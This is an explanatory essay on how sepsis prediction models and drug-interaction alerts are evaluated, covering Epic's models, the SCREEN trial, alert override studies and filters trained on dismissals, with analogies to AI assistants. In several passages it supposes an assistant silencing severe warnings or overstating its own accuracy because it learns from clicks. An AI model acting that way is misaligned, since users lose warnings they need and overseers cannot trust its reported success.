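Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

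| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so doctors would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

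One reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's prescription could raise the score. Another is that early sepsis is harder to detect. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores and background information, without doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it also depended on doctors' actions.

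The last row may slightly understate performance, because a doctor can order a lactate test without having recognised sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of recognition, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor.

### Version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7%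 to 14% for the original.

The new version was also much better at detecting sepsis before clinicians suspected it. The AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. For patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system.

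Some of that lead may not be real, because doctors could see the alerts. An order that the researchers counted as a doctor's own suspicion may have been a response to the alert. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

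In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the new version at three Massachusetts hospitals while its alerts were hidden from clinicians, so its scores could not influence anyone's care. It had an AUROC of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 62%, so the improvement is probably real. But its positive predictive value was 14.5%, which means about six false alarms for every true one.

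### How long to wait before calling a warning false

If an alert fires on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Wednesday, researchers could count it as an early success or a false alarm. The choice makes a large difference. Wong, Currey and colleagues took every score above the threshold and calculated how often sepsis followed within different periods:

| Sepsis followed within | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
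|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| The rest of the hospital stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

In Oregon, 98% of high scores counted as false alarms after four hours, but only 74% still did by the time the patient went home. Judging later isn't always fairer, because sepsis that appears nine days after a high score may be unrelated to what the software detected.

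Results also depend on how a study defines sepsis. Most recent studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Dutta and colleagues compared several definitions and found that the new Epic model's accuracy and lead time varied considerably between them. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert can therefore come hours before a patient meets the definition and still be too late to help a good doctor, who would already have started treatment.

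More fundamentally, the definition of sepsis depends partly on how doctors respond. Researchers usually treat an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a doctor dismisses a correct alert and nobody treats the patient, the patient doesn't count as a sepsis case and the alert counts as a false alarm. If a doctor believes a mistaken alert and orders a culture and antibiotics, the patient already meets half of the definition.

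Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But the old version had been alerting doctors in the same hospitals, so the rate could already have been too high.

Delayed outcomes also make it risky to mute an alert for a while after it fires, as hospitals often do to reduce interruptions. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting alerts for eight hours after each one. When each score was judged separately, the model's AUROC was only 0.62 without muting and fell to 0.53 with it, barely better than chance. The researchers think this is probably because a patient who is going to develop sepsis often sets off an alert too early. That alert counts as false, and the mute then covers the hours when a second alert would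 have been correct. A snooze button on an assistant's reminders could likewise block a reminder that would have come at the right time.

### Do patients do better when doctors respond?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking whether patients survive. The best-known survival result comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. In their 2022 study, Adams and colleagues analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, so they did not credit the system for detecting treatment that had already begun.

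Mortality was 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Prompt responses may have saved lives, but nobody assigned patients to a prompt or slow response, so the difference could have other causes. Freethink notes that slow responses may have come from smaller or overwhelmed teams, whose patients might do worse with or without an alert.

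To see how large this effect could be, suppose that confirming an alert does nothing for the patient, and that clinicians confirm alerts faster when they have enough staff.

| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---:|---:|
| Well-staffed shifts | 400 patients, 40 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 10 deaths (10%) |
| Overstretched shifts | 200 patients, 32 deaths (16%) | 300 patients, 48 deaths (16%) |
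| All shifts | 600 patients, 72 deaths (12%) | 400 patients, 58 deaths (14.5%) |

On either kind of shift, a quick confirmation makes no difference to mortality. But across both kinds of shift combined, mortality is 17% lower among patients with quick confirmations, because more of them came in on well-staffed shifts.

Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many such factors as possible, and the 18.7% may well reflect a real benefit. However, statistical adjustment can only account for measured differences. How obvious a patient's sepsis was could also bias the result, in either direction. Clinicians confirm obvious cases quickly, but some cases are obvious because the patient is already very ill. The comparison also covers only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out any harm from unnecessary antibiotics after false alarms.

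A randomised trial accounts for differences in staffing and in how obvious cases are, because it assigns alerts at random. The largest is SCREEN, which Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. It covered 60,055 admissions to 43 wards in five Saudi Arabian hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The software checked for at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Every ward started with the alerts hidden from staff, and the wards then switched to visible alerts at different times, in random order.

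In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those with hidden alerts. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The adjustment matters so much because visible alerts came later in the trial, which ran into the Covid-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had Covid, compared with 5.2% of the others. The analysis has to account for that difference, so its result depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from everything else that was changing. After adjustment, patients with visible alerts were also more likely to have a cardiac arrest call, to start dialysis or a similar kidney treatment, and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics.

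Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for emphasising the relative reduction and never discussing whether such a small absolute difference matters to patients. It also criticises the article's conclusion for not making clear that the trial counted only deaths in hospital.

The hidden alerts provide a baseline for judging responses to the visible ones. Among patients who set off an alert, 80.8% received new antibiotics during their stay when staff could see the alert, compared with 72.2% when it was hidden. If the two groups were otherwise alike, showing the alert accounted for only about 9 of the 81 percentage points, and an assistant that treated 80.8% as its response rate would greatly overestimate its effect.

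Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, combined seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients, all from before SCREEN was published. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients with alerts got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average. The best estimate is close to SCREEN's, but these smaller trials could not establish on their own that alerts improve survival.

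Individual trials also show that doctors can respond as intended without any visible effect on survival. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, researchers paged doctors about patients at risk of missing part of the recommended treatment. Doctors placed the recommended orders for 29.6% of these patients and 21.1% of the control group, but mortality was 8.4% in the paged group and 8.3% in the control group. More recently, Clinical Trials Arena reported on a trial in which doctors received feedback from an AI tool. Compliance with a US standard for sepsis care was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it, but the tool had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days.

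Both trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit (the paging trial had fewer than 60 deaths in each group). The 2026 review describes better results from a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, which tested an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. An assistant that treated every recommended order as a success would have drawn the same conclusion from all three trials, although only the last one showed that patients did better.

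### Four patients and two labels

Suppose a system learns either from the doctor's response or from what later happens to the patient. If it uses the response, it counts a warning as good when the doctor acts on it. If it uses the outcome, it counts a warning as good when the harm it predicted occurs. Here are four hypothetical sepsis alerts:

| Patient when the alert fires | Doctor's response | Later outcome | Label from response | Label from outcome | Was the warning warranted? |
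|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has sepsis, already on antibiotics | Dismisses | Recovers | Bad | Bad | No |
| Has no infection | Dismisses | Stays well | Bad | Bad | No |
| Has early sepsis, untreated | Dismisses | Organs fail | Bad | Good | Yes |
| Has early sepsis, untreated | Gives antibiotics | Stays well | Good | Bad | Yes |

Judging a sepsis alert by the doctor's response gives the wrong label when the doctor misses a case, and judging it by the patient's outcome gives the wrong label when the doctor treats a case successfully. When a patient is already on antibiotics, both methods correctly label the alert as unnecessary. But a system that learned from those labels that the patient was not in danger would become worse at recognising sepsis.

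Combining the labels, so that a warning counts as bad only when the doctor dismisses it and no harm follows, would still misjudge some alerts. The rule gets all four cases right, but it would count an alert as good even if it led a trusting doctor to give antibiotics to a patient with no infection. It would also count a wrong dismissal as right whenever the patient came to no harm, which is the usual result with drug alerts.

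Learning from outcomes alone has a stranger effect. Let *r* be the share of warnings for which the danger is real, *h* the share of those that people act on, and *v* the share of harm that acting prevents. Then the share of warnings followed by harm is

*r* × (1 − *h* × *v*).

Suppose the danger is real for 30% of warnings, and acting on a warning prevents two thirds of the harm. If people act on all the real warnings, harm follows 10% of warnings. If they act on one in ten, harm follows 28%. An assistant that learned from these outcomes, and showed a warning only when it predicted at least a 25% chance of harm, would stop warning the people who act on its warnings while still warning those who mostly ignore them.

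### Deadlines and backups

When an assistant warns that a user may miss a deadline, the deadline at least sets a date when the outcome will be known. Until then, the assistant should not count the warning as right or wrong, whatever the user clicked. Someone who dismisses a warning on Monday about a report due on Friday may be planning to write it on Wednesday.

A failing backup may have no such date. People often discover that a backup is broken only when they need a lost file, which could be years later or never. An assistant that treated a month without trouble as proof of a false alarm would almost always conclude that backup warnings are unnecessary. But it can test the backup directly by trying to restore a file. If it does so before anyone makes repairs, the result doesn't depend on whether the user heeded the warning. Sepsis researchers have no equivalent test, so they have to rely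 on definitions that include the doctor's own orders.

A deadline warning is harder to check, because a user who heeds it may then finish the report on time. The assistant should at least record what the user had already done when the warning appeared. A burst of late-night editing may indicate that a report is in trouble, but it also means the user already knows. Counting warnings sent after the editing began could make the assistant look more accurate than it is, as happened with the first Epic model when researchers included predictions made after treatment.

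Finishing on time does not prove the warning helped, either. As with the antibiotics in SCREEN, the assistant would need to know how often users meet similar deadlines when it doesn't warn them.

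## What is lost when frequently dismissed warnings are switched off?

Judging alerts by patient outcomes is slow, so some hospitals switch off the alerts that staff override most often. An assistant that learns from dismissals does much the same thing automatically. This approach is attractive because it needs only a log of clicks, not patient records or expert reviewers.

### Fewer interruptions

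Switching alerts off reduces interruptions. At Gunma University Hospital in Japan, 81% of the prescribers who answered a survey said they saw too many alerts, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. The hospital removed two types of alert. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* that this ended about 13,000 interruptions a month.

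One of the two alerts told doctors that they were prescribing a "powerful drug", without asking them to do anything. The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, which would reduce the hospital's revenue under a government measure against overprescribing. After the change, doctors did not prescribe "powerful drugs" more often. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, so that alert had apparently influenced some doctors, even though it ranked second most problematic in the survey. The researchers observed no harm to patients.

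Other hospitals have found many alerts to remove. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut its interruptive drug interaction alerts by 40%, partly by using data from patients' records to filter them. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* calculates that a hospital could eliminate 32% of its irrelevant alerts by switching off four alerts and refining others.

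It is less clear that staff respond better to the alerts that remain. Takizawa and colleagues tracked prescriptions, not responses to other alerts. In the monitor project described earlier, responses were no faster four months after a 70% cut in alarms. And an override rate can fall simply because the hospital has removed alerts that everyone overrode.

The best evidence of an improvement comes from a 2024 trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, reported by Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only of high-risk drug interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After statistical adjustment, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *Drug–drug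 interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, adds that patients spent less time in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they gave.

However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a few good ones, so the 12% combines the effects of removing bad alerts and adding useful ones. The units also chose which alerts to keep by how dangerous the drug combination was for intensive-care patients, not by how often doctors overrode them. A hospital that switches off the alerts doctors override most will get the same result only if those alerts are also the least useful.

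### Twenty-four alerts in Rotterdam

Doctors at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam complained about useless alerts, so the pharmacist in charge of the ordering software tried to find some the hospital could safely switch off. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) describes the resulting study, first published in 2008.

In October 2005, doctors at the hospital overrode 1,963 drug interaction alerts of 86 different kinds. Van der Sijs chose 24 kinds that accounted for 72% of these overrides and showed them to 24 people, six each from internal medicine, cardiology, surgery and the hospital pharmacy. Each person said whether the hospital could switch off each kind without endangering patients.

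The 24 voters did not unanimously agree to drop any of the alerts. The most popular candidate got 13 votes, and only two others got 12. Those three alerts accounted for 244 overrides, so even if half the votes had been enough, the hospital would have eliminated only 12% of the interaction alerts its doctors overrode.

These are the four alerts that doctors overrode most often:

| Drug combination | Overrides in the month | Votes to switch off (of 24) |
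|---|---:|---:|
| ACE inhibitor and diuretic | 312 | 7 |
| Selective beta-blocker and insulin | 160 | 13 |
| Two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm | 154 | 0 |
| ACE inhibitor and potassium-saving diuretic | 112 | 9 |

Across all 24 alerts, doctors were somewhat more willing to drop the ones with more overrides (a correlation of 0.44). But nobody who was asked wanted to lose the alert in the third row, although doctors overrode it about five times a day. An assistant that judged alerts only by how often they were dismissed would have silenced it.

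The disagreement arose partly because departments work differently. The combination in the last row can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level. Internists and cardiologists often wanted to drop alerts about potassium because they measured it routinely anyway. Surgeons admitted that they didn't, and none of the six voted to drop this alert. The software could only switch an alert off for the whole hospital. An assistant that pools dismissals from all its users has the same problem, because dismissals by cardiologists could switch off an alert that surgeons need.

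The most common argument for dropping an alert was that doctors already knew the information in it. Van der Sijs doubts that this reason is safe, citing a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from carrying out a good plan badly, for example because the doctor was busy or interrupted. A warning can still catch such errors when the doctor already knows about the danger.

The ACE inhibitor alert at the top of the table was usually irrelevant because it fired whether the patient started the ACE inhibitor or the diuretic first, a difference the software could have detected. ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure, and diuretics make the body shed water. Starting an ACE inhibitor in a patient who already takes a diuretic can make blood pressure fall dangerously, so the first doses should be low. Adding a diuretic for a patient who already takes an ACE inhibitor needs no such precaution.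 Most overrides of the alert were justified.

Van der Sijs also tested doctors on simulated patients, including one for whom this alert mattered. Most of the doctors handled it incorrectly, probably because they had learned to dismiss it. Switching it off would have spared them hundreds of interruptions but left that patient with no warning. Some other Dutch hospitals had software that checked which drug came first, so it could drop the useless alerts and keep the useful ones. Alerts that depended on the order of the drugs made up 21% of all overrides at Erasmus, so this repair would have prevented more overrides than switching off the three alerts with the most votes.

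Repairing an alert may also be better than switching it off when it has other faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one meant to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list when it should have used the admission diagnosis, and nurses could not respond from within it. They had good reason to find the alert annoying, but some of their patients would still have needed the assessment.

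### Half the alerts and half the dangers

In 2007 the Dutch national drug database narrowed the heart rhythm alert that nobody at Erasmus had wanted to lose. Many drugs can lengthen the QT interval, a part of each heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and taking two of them together may cause a life-threatening arrhythmia. After reviewing the literature, experts decided that the alert should fire mainly when both drugs had a proven risk.

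Van der Sijs applied the new rule to patients whose doctors had overridden the old alert in 2006. The analysis covered 49 patients who had an ECG before the override and another within a month after it. By European criteria, the QT interval in 15 of them was long enough, or had increased enough, to put them at risk.

| | Alert under the new rule | No alert under the new rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patient at risk | 7 | 8 |
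| Patient not at risk | 16 | 18 |

The new rule would have removed 26 of the 49 alerts, including the warnings for 8 of the 15 patients at risk. The share of alerts that were correct hardly changed, from 31% to 30%, so deleting half the alerts at random would have worked about as well. The experts had looked only at the drugs, while much of the danger came from patient factors such as age, heart disease and kidney function.

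The sample is small, and patients who get two ECGs are probably sicker than most, so the 31% would be lower across the whole hospital. The patients at risk had worrying ECGs, not actual arrhythmias. But the study compared each missing alert with a measurement of the patient, which can't be done by counting overrides. A hospital that looked only at its logs would have seen the number of alerts fall by half and might have called the change a success.

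### How unevenly alerts prevent harm

A hospital could switch off most of its alerts with little loss if nearly all the benefit came from a few. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009), in *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, tried to measure how the benefit is spread. They used 279,476 prescriptions that set off alerts in the first half of 2006, written by 2,321 Massachusetts clinicians who worked outside hospitals. A panel of four physicians and three pharmacists (Drug Store News, *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives*) judged how likely each common drug interaction was to harm a patient, and how badly.

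Weingart and colleagues used the panel's judgements to estimate that the alerts had prevented 402 adverse drug events, of which 49 were potentially serious, 125 significant and 228 minor. They estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one event. About 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events and 78% of the money saved.

The estimate of 331 alerts per event doesn't follow from the other totals, since 279,476 alerts divided by 402 events is 695. An estimate of 331 implies about 133,000 alerts, which may be the number that involved the interactions the panel reviewed. The estimate of 402 events is also very rough, with an interquartile range of 133 to 846. With 133,000 alerts, that range gives about 160 to 1,000 alerts per event.

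Ten percent of the alerts prevented about 241 of the 402 events, or 60%. This is a strong argument for removing alerts, and Weingart and colleagues recommend suppressing the low-value ones. But if a health system switched off the other 90%, it would no longer prevent the remaining 161 or so events. Those were probably milder on average, since they accounted for only 22% of the savings.

Clinicians could make up the difference if they then paid more attention to the remaining alerts. Those alerts would have to prevent two thirds more events than before to bring the total from 241 back to 402. If clinicians had been accepting 9% of them, they would need to accept about 15%. That seems achievable, although nobody in this study tested it.

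This calculation depends on keeping the right 10%. The panel identified them by thinking about likelihood and severity. If a health system kept 10% of its alerts at random, it would prevent only about 40 of the 402 events. Choosing by override rate might do little better where clinicians override nearly everything. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) analysed 233,537 alerts from a similar period in three US states, and American Medical News (2009) gives its results by severity:

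| Severity of the interaction | Alerts | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 143,943 | 89.6% |
| Moderate | 67,973 | 92.7% |
| Low | 17,747 | 92.9% |

Clinicians accepted 10.4% of the most severe alerts and 7.1% of the least severe. A system that kept only alerts accepted more than 25% of the time would drop all three severity groups. The severity labels may have been part of the problem, since the software classed 63% of these interactions as highly severe.

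Severity sometimes makes a larger difference. At one hospital in van der Sijs's review of earlier studies, clinicians overrode 27% of the most serious overdose alerts and 53% of less serious ones. Clinicians can respond to severity when an alert gives them reason to, but designers can't count on them to do so.

### Filters that predict the click

A hospital can train a model to predict how a doctor will respond to each alert, and hide only those the doctor would probably override, instead of switching off a whole type of alert. An early example, *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), used 6,453 prescriptions from a hospital in Taiwan. Each had set off an alert about a mismatch between a drug and the patient's illness, and was labelled by whether the doctor accepted or rejected the alert.

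Poly and colleagues' best model was very good at telling the alerts that doctors accepted from those they rejected, with an AUROC of 0.94. It correctly identified 87% of the accepted alerts, so it would have hidden the other 13%. The researchers suggest hiding the alerts that a doctor would probably reject, or showing them without interrupting the doctor, and emailing the doctor a weekly report of them.

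The model's inputs included the doctor's identity, which presumably made it more accurate, because some doctors reject far more alerts than others. But two doctors could then write the same prescription for the same kind of patient and only one would see the alert. The other might miss it because they habitually dismiss alerts, which is a poor reason to think they need fewer warnings.

*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field up to May 2023 and found ten studies in hospitals, including the one by Poly and colleagues. Hospitals had put only two of the models into practice, and no team had tested its model at a hospital other than the one that supplied the data. Some models learned to predict what users would do, as in Poly's study and a much larger one by Liu and colleagues in 2022 (not the Liu who worked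 on proactive agents). Others learned to detect prescription mistakes, as in studies led by Balestra, Corny, Lee and Segal.

| Study | What the model predicted | Main result | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly, 2020 | Doctor's response | Identified 87% of accepted alerts | No |
| Liu, 2022 | User's response | Could hide 54% of alerts | No |
| Balestra, 2021 | Orders needing a pharmacist's intervention | Found 99%, but 91% of flags were false | No |
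| Corny, 2020 | Prescribing errors | Found 74%, and 26% of flags were false | No |
| Lee, 2022 | Prescribing errors | Cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month | Yes |
| Segal, 2019 | Prescribing errors | Alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older system | Yes |

Graafsma and colleagues tabulate no rates of harm to patients. Corny's study came closest, by checking the errors that the model had missed. None was life-threatening, but with only 412 patients in the test, a rare fatal error could easily have been absent.

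The study by Liu and colleagues, which used nearly 3.5 million alerts from a US medical centre, shows how safe a filter can look when users' responses are its labels. The filter could hide 54% of all alerts while keeping at least 99% of those that users acted on. The review's figures imply that users acted on about 9% of alerts. So out of every 1,000 alerts, the filter would hide 540, and users would have acted on only about one of those.

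Users would have dismissed the other 539 hidden warnings anyway, so the study counts hiding them as a benefit with no downside. Suppose just 5% of those dismissals were mistakes, a low share compared with most reviews of patients' records. The filter would then hide 27 warranted warnings in addition to the one users would have acted on, but its reported sensitivity would still be 99%.

Segal's study has the opposite problem, because its model was so selective. It ran in one internal medicine department in Israel alongside the hospital's older alerts. Clinicians changed something in response to 43% of the new alerts and 5.3% of the old ones, which sounds like a huge improvement. But the number of alerts matters too:

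| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Older system | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that led to a change | 20 | 1.7 |

If the hospital had replaced the old alerts with the new ones, doctors would have seen 99% fewer alerts but also made about 90% fewer changes in response to them. Many of the changes prompted by the old system may have been trivial. The new model also checked for problems after the prescription, which the old system did not do, and these accounted for 60% of its alerts. The new model looks valuable as an addition to the old system, which is how it was used here, but replacing the old system would require evidence that the lost changes had not mattered.

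### If the doctor would have dismissed it anyway

Designers of these filters can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that hiding an alert the doctor would have overridden changes nothing for the patient and saves the doctor a click.

A dismissed alert can still be useful. In the blood pressure trial described earlier, doctors often dismissed an alert and then followed its advice from another screen. An override can also trigger a second check. At Erasmus, the software logged every overridden alert for the pharmacy to review. An alert that has been switched off would not appear in that log unless the hospital recorded it some other way. The weekly report that Poly and colleagues propose would preserve some of this checking, but a week may be too late for a patient on a dangerous combination of drugs.

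Hiding an alert also assumes that doctors will always respond to it as they do now. They may be dismissing a warning because it appears too early or does not explain the danger, and they may start to accept it if the hospital fixes the timing or wording. But a filter trained on their earlier dismissals would keep hiding the warning, so nobody would find out whether the fix worked.

More recent work has looked for better labels. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses statements in patients' records that they have tolerated a drug, which are good evidence against an allergy alert regardless of how the doctor responded. Harm remains harder to measure, and *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) still includes trials with adverse drug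 events as the main outcome in its list of priorities for the field.

### Severe dangers

A system that learns from clicks can silence a valuable warning even if its users never make a mistake, because a click doesn't record how much was at stake.

A message is worth showing when its probability of being correct is above *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *B* is the gain from a correct message and *C* the loss from a useless one. If a useless message always wastes one minute, a meeting reminder that saves three minutes has a threshold of 25%, as before. A correct warning about a failing backup saves 999 minutes, about two days of work, so its threshold is 0.1%.

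Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 reminders and 1,000 backup warnings. The reminders are correct 30% of the time and the backup warnings 1%. The user accepts every correct message and dismisses every useless one. The assistant learns from the simplified Cursor rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a dismissal.

| | Meeting reminders | Backup warnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 300 | 10 |
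| Useless | 700 | 990 |
| Minutes gained from correct messages | 900 | 9,990 |
| Minutes wasted by useless ones | 700 | 990 |
| Net gain to the user, in minutes | 200 | 9,000 |
| Total reward to the assistant | +50 | −240 |

The assistant would keep the reminders and stop the backup warnings, although the backup warnings are worth 45 times as much to the user. It would make this mistake because it gives every acceptance the same value.

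Real users also miss some correct warnings, which raises the threshold. If they act on a share *a* of the correct ones, and a warning they ignore wastes a minute like any other, the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* / (*a* × (*B* + *C*)).

If users act on only one correct backup warning in ten, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below 25%. So the likelihood that people will dismiss a warning is some reason to switch it off, but for a severe danger, they would have to dismiss nearly all the correct warnings before silence became the better choice.

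With a low threshold, the user in this example sees 99 useless backup warnings for every correct one, and might stop reading the assistant's messages altogether. The net gain of 9,000 minutes comes to nine minutes per warning. If each warning also lost the user more than nine minutes by making them less responsive to later messages, the assistant would do better not to send them.

An assistant could use different rewards for different kinds of message, but it would have to get the values from somewhere other than clicks. In the three-state study, acceptance rates for the most and least severe interactions differed by only about three percentage points. Anyone who tried to work out the stakes from those rates would conclude that the two groups mattered about equally. Designers would have to set *B* themselves, or ask experts, as Weingart and colleagues did. (Keeping some warnings beyond the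 reach of dismissals altogether is another option, with its own costs.)

### Rare dangers

Giving severe warnings a high value doesn't help if the assistant has concluded that the danger never happens. When a danger is rare, the assistant needs a surprisingly long run of dismissals to tell a useless warning from a vital one.

Suppose that 1 warning in 300 prevents serious harm. The probability that a particular warning does not is 299/300, so the probability that 100 warnings include no such case is

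(299/300)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 72%.

An assistant, or a doctor, could therefore see 100 dismissals in a row with nothing at stake and still be dealing with a warning that matters. A rate of 1 in 300 is close to the estimate by Weingart and colleagues of one adverse event of any kind for every 331 alerts. Most of those events were minor, though. Their figures imply only about one potentially serious event per 2,700 alerts, which makes the problem much worse:

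| Dismissals | Chance of no serious case if the rate is 1 in 300 | Chance of no serious case if the rate is 1 in 2,700 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 97% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 72% | 96% |
| 300 | 37% | 89% |
| 900 | 5% | 72% |
| 8,100 | Practically zero | 5% |

The table also gives the number of dismissals someone would need to review, without finding a serious case, to show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious cases is below a given level. That number is about three divided by the rate. If someone reviews 900 dismissals and finds no serious case, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 300, because a higher rate would have produced at least one serious case in more than 95% of such samples. To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,700, they would need about 8,100 dismissals with no serious case.

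People are just as easily misled by a small number of cases. When van der Sijs interviewed doctors about which alerts to drop, some called an alert "not serious" because they had never seen the reaction it warned of. A doctor who has prescribed a combination 100 times without trouble has learned something about its common side effects, but very little about a danger that affects one patient in 2,700.

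A dismissal counts toward the 900 only if someone has checked that it was harmless. A user who dismissed a certain warning once a day would take about two and a half years to produce 900 dismissals. A company with millions of users could collect that many in minutes, but checking them would still take 150 hours at ten minutes each.

Pooling users can also hide a danger that affects only some of them. Suppose the danger affects only people with kidney disease, who make up 5% of users. A random sample of 900 dismissals would include about 45 of theirs. If 1 in 300 of their dismissals led to serious harm, the chance of finding no case among those 45 would be 86%. To rule out that rate for them, the company would need to review 900 dismissals from people with kidney disease.

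Hospitals with many alerts can reach these numbers quickly. At Gunma, the two alerts the hospital removed had fired about 13,000 times a month, or more than 900 times in three days. The researchers could still count the prescriptions that would have set them off, so they could in principle have checked the patients' records for a random sample. Finding no harm in that sample would have put an upper limit on the risk. Without such a check, harm is found only if someone notices that a patient was harmed and connects it with an alert that never appeared.

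## What can go wrong when an assistant learns to stay quiet?

When a hospital switches off an alert, someone has made a decision that others can question, and the hospital can look up the patients the alert would have covered. An assistant that learns from dismissals can stop sending a kind of message without anyone deciding that it should. When a user dismisses a useless message, the assistant becomes less likely to send another, but the user can't respond to a useful message that the assistant withheld, so the data it learns from doesn't record that mistake.

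### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied this kind of one-sided feedback for more than 30 years. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) considers a learner that sees items one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. The learner gets the right answer only for items it accepts, whereas in the standard version of the problem it gets the answer after every decision.

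The name comes from a simple picture. Someone sorting apples can tell whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. Tasting a good apple wastes it, but an apple that goes by untasted could be good or bad, and the sorter doesn't learn which. For an assistant, showing a message is like tasting an apple:

| | Message would have helped | Message would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows it | User usually accepts | User usually dismisses |
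| Assistant withholds it | No response | No response |

The two cells in the bottom row are identical, although one is a mistake and the other is exactly what the designers wanted.

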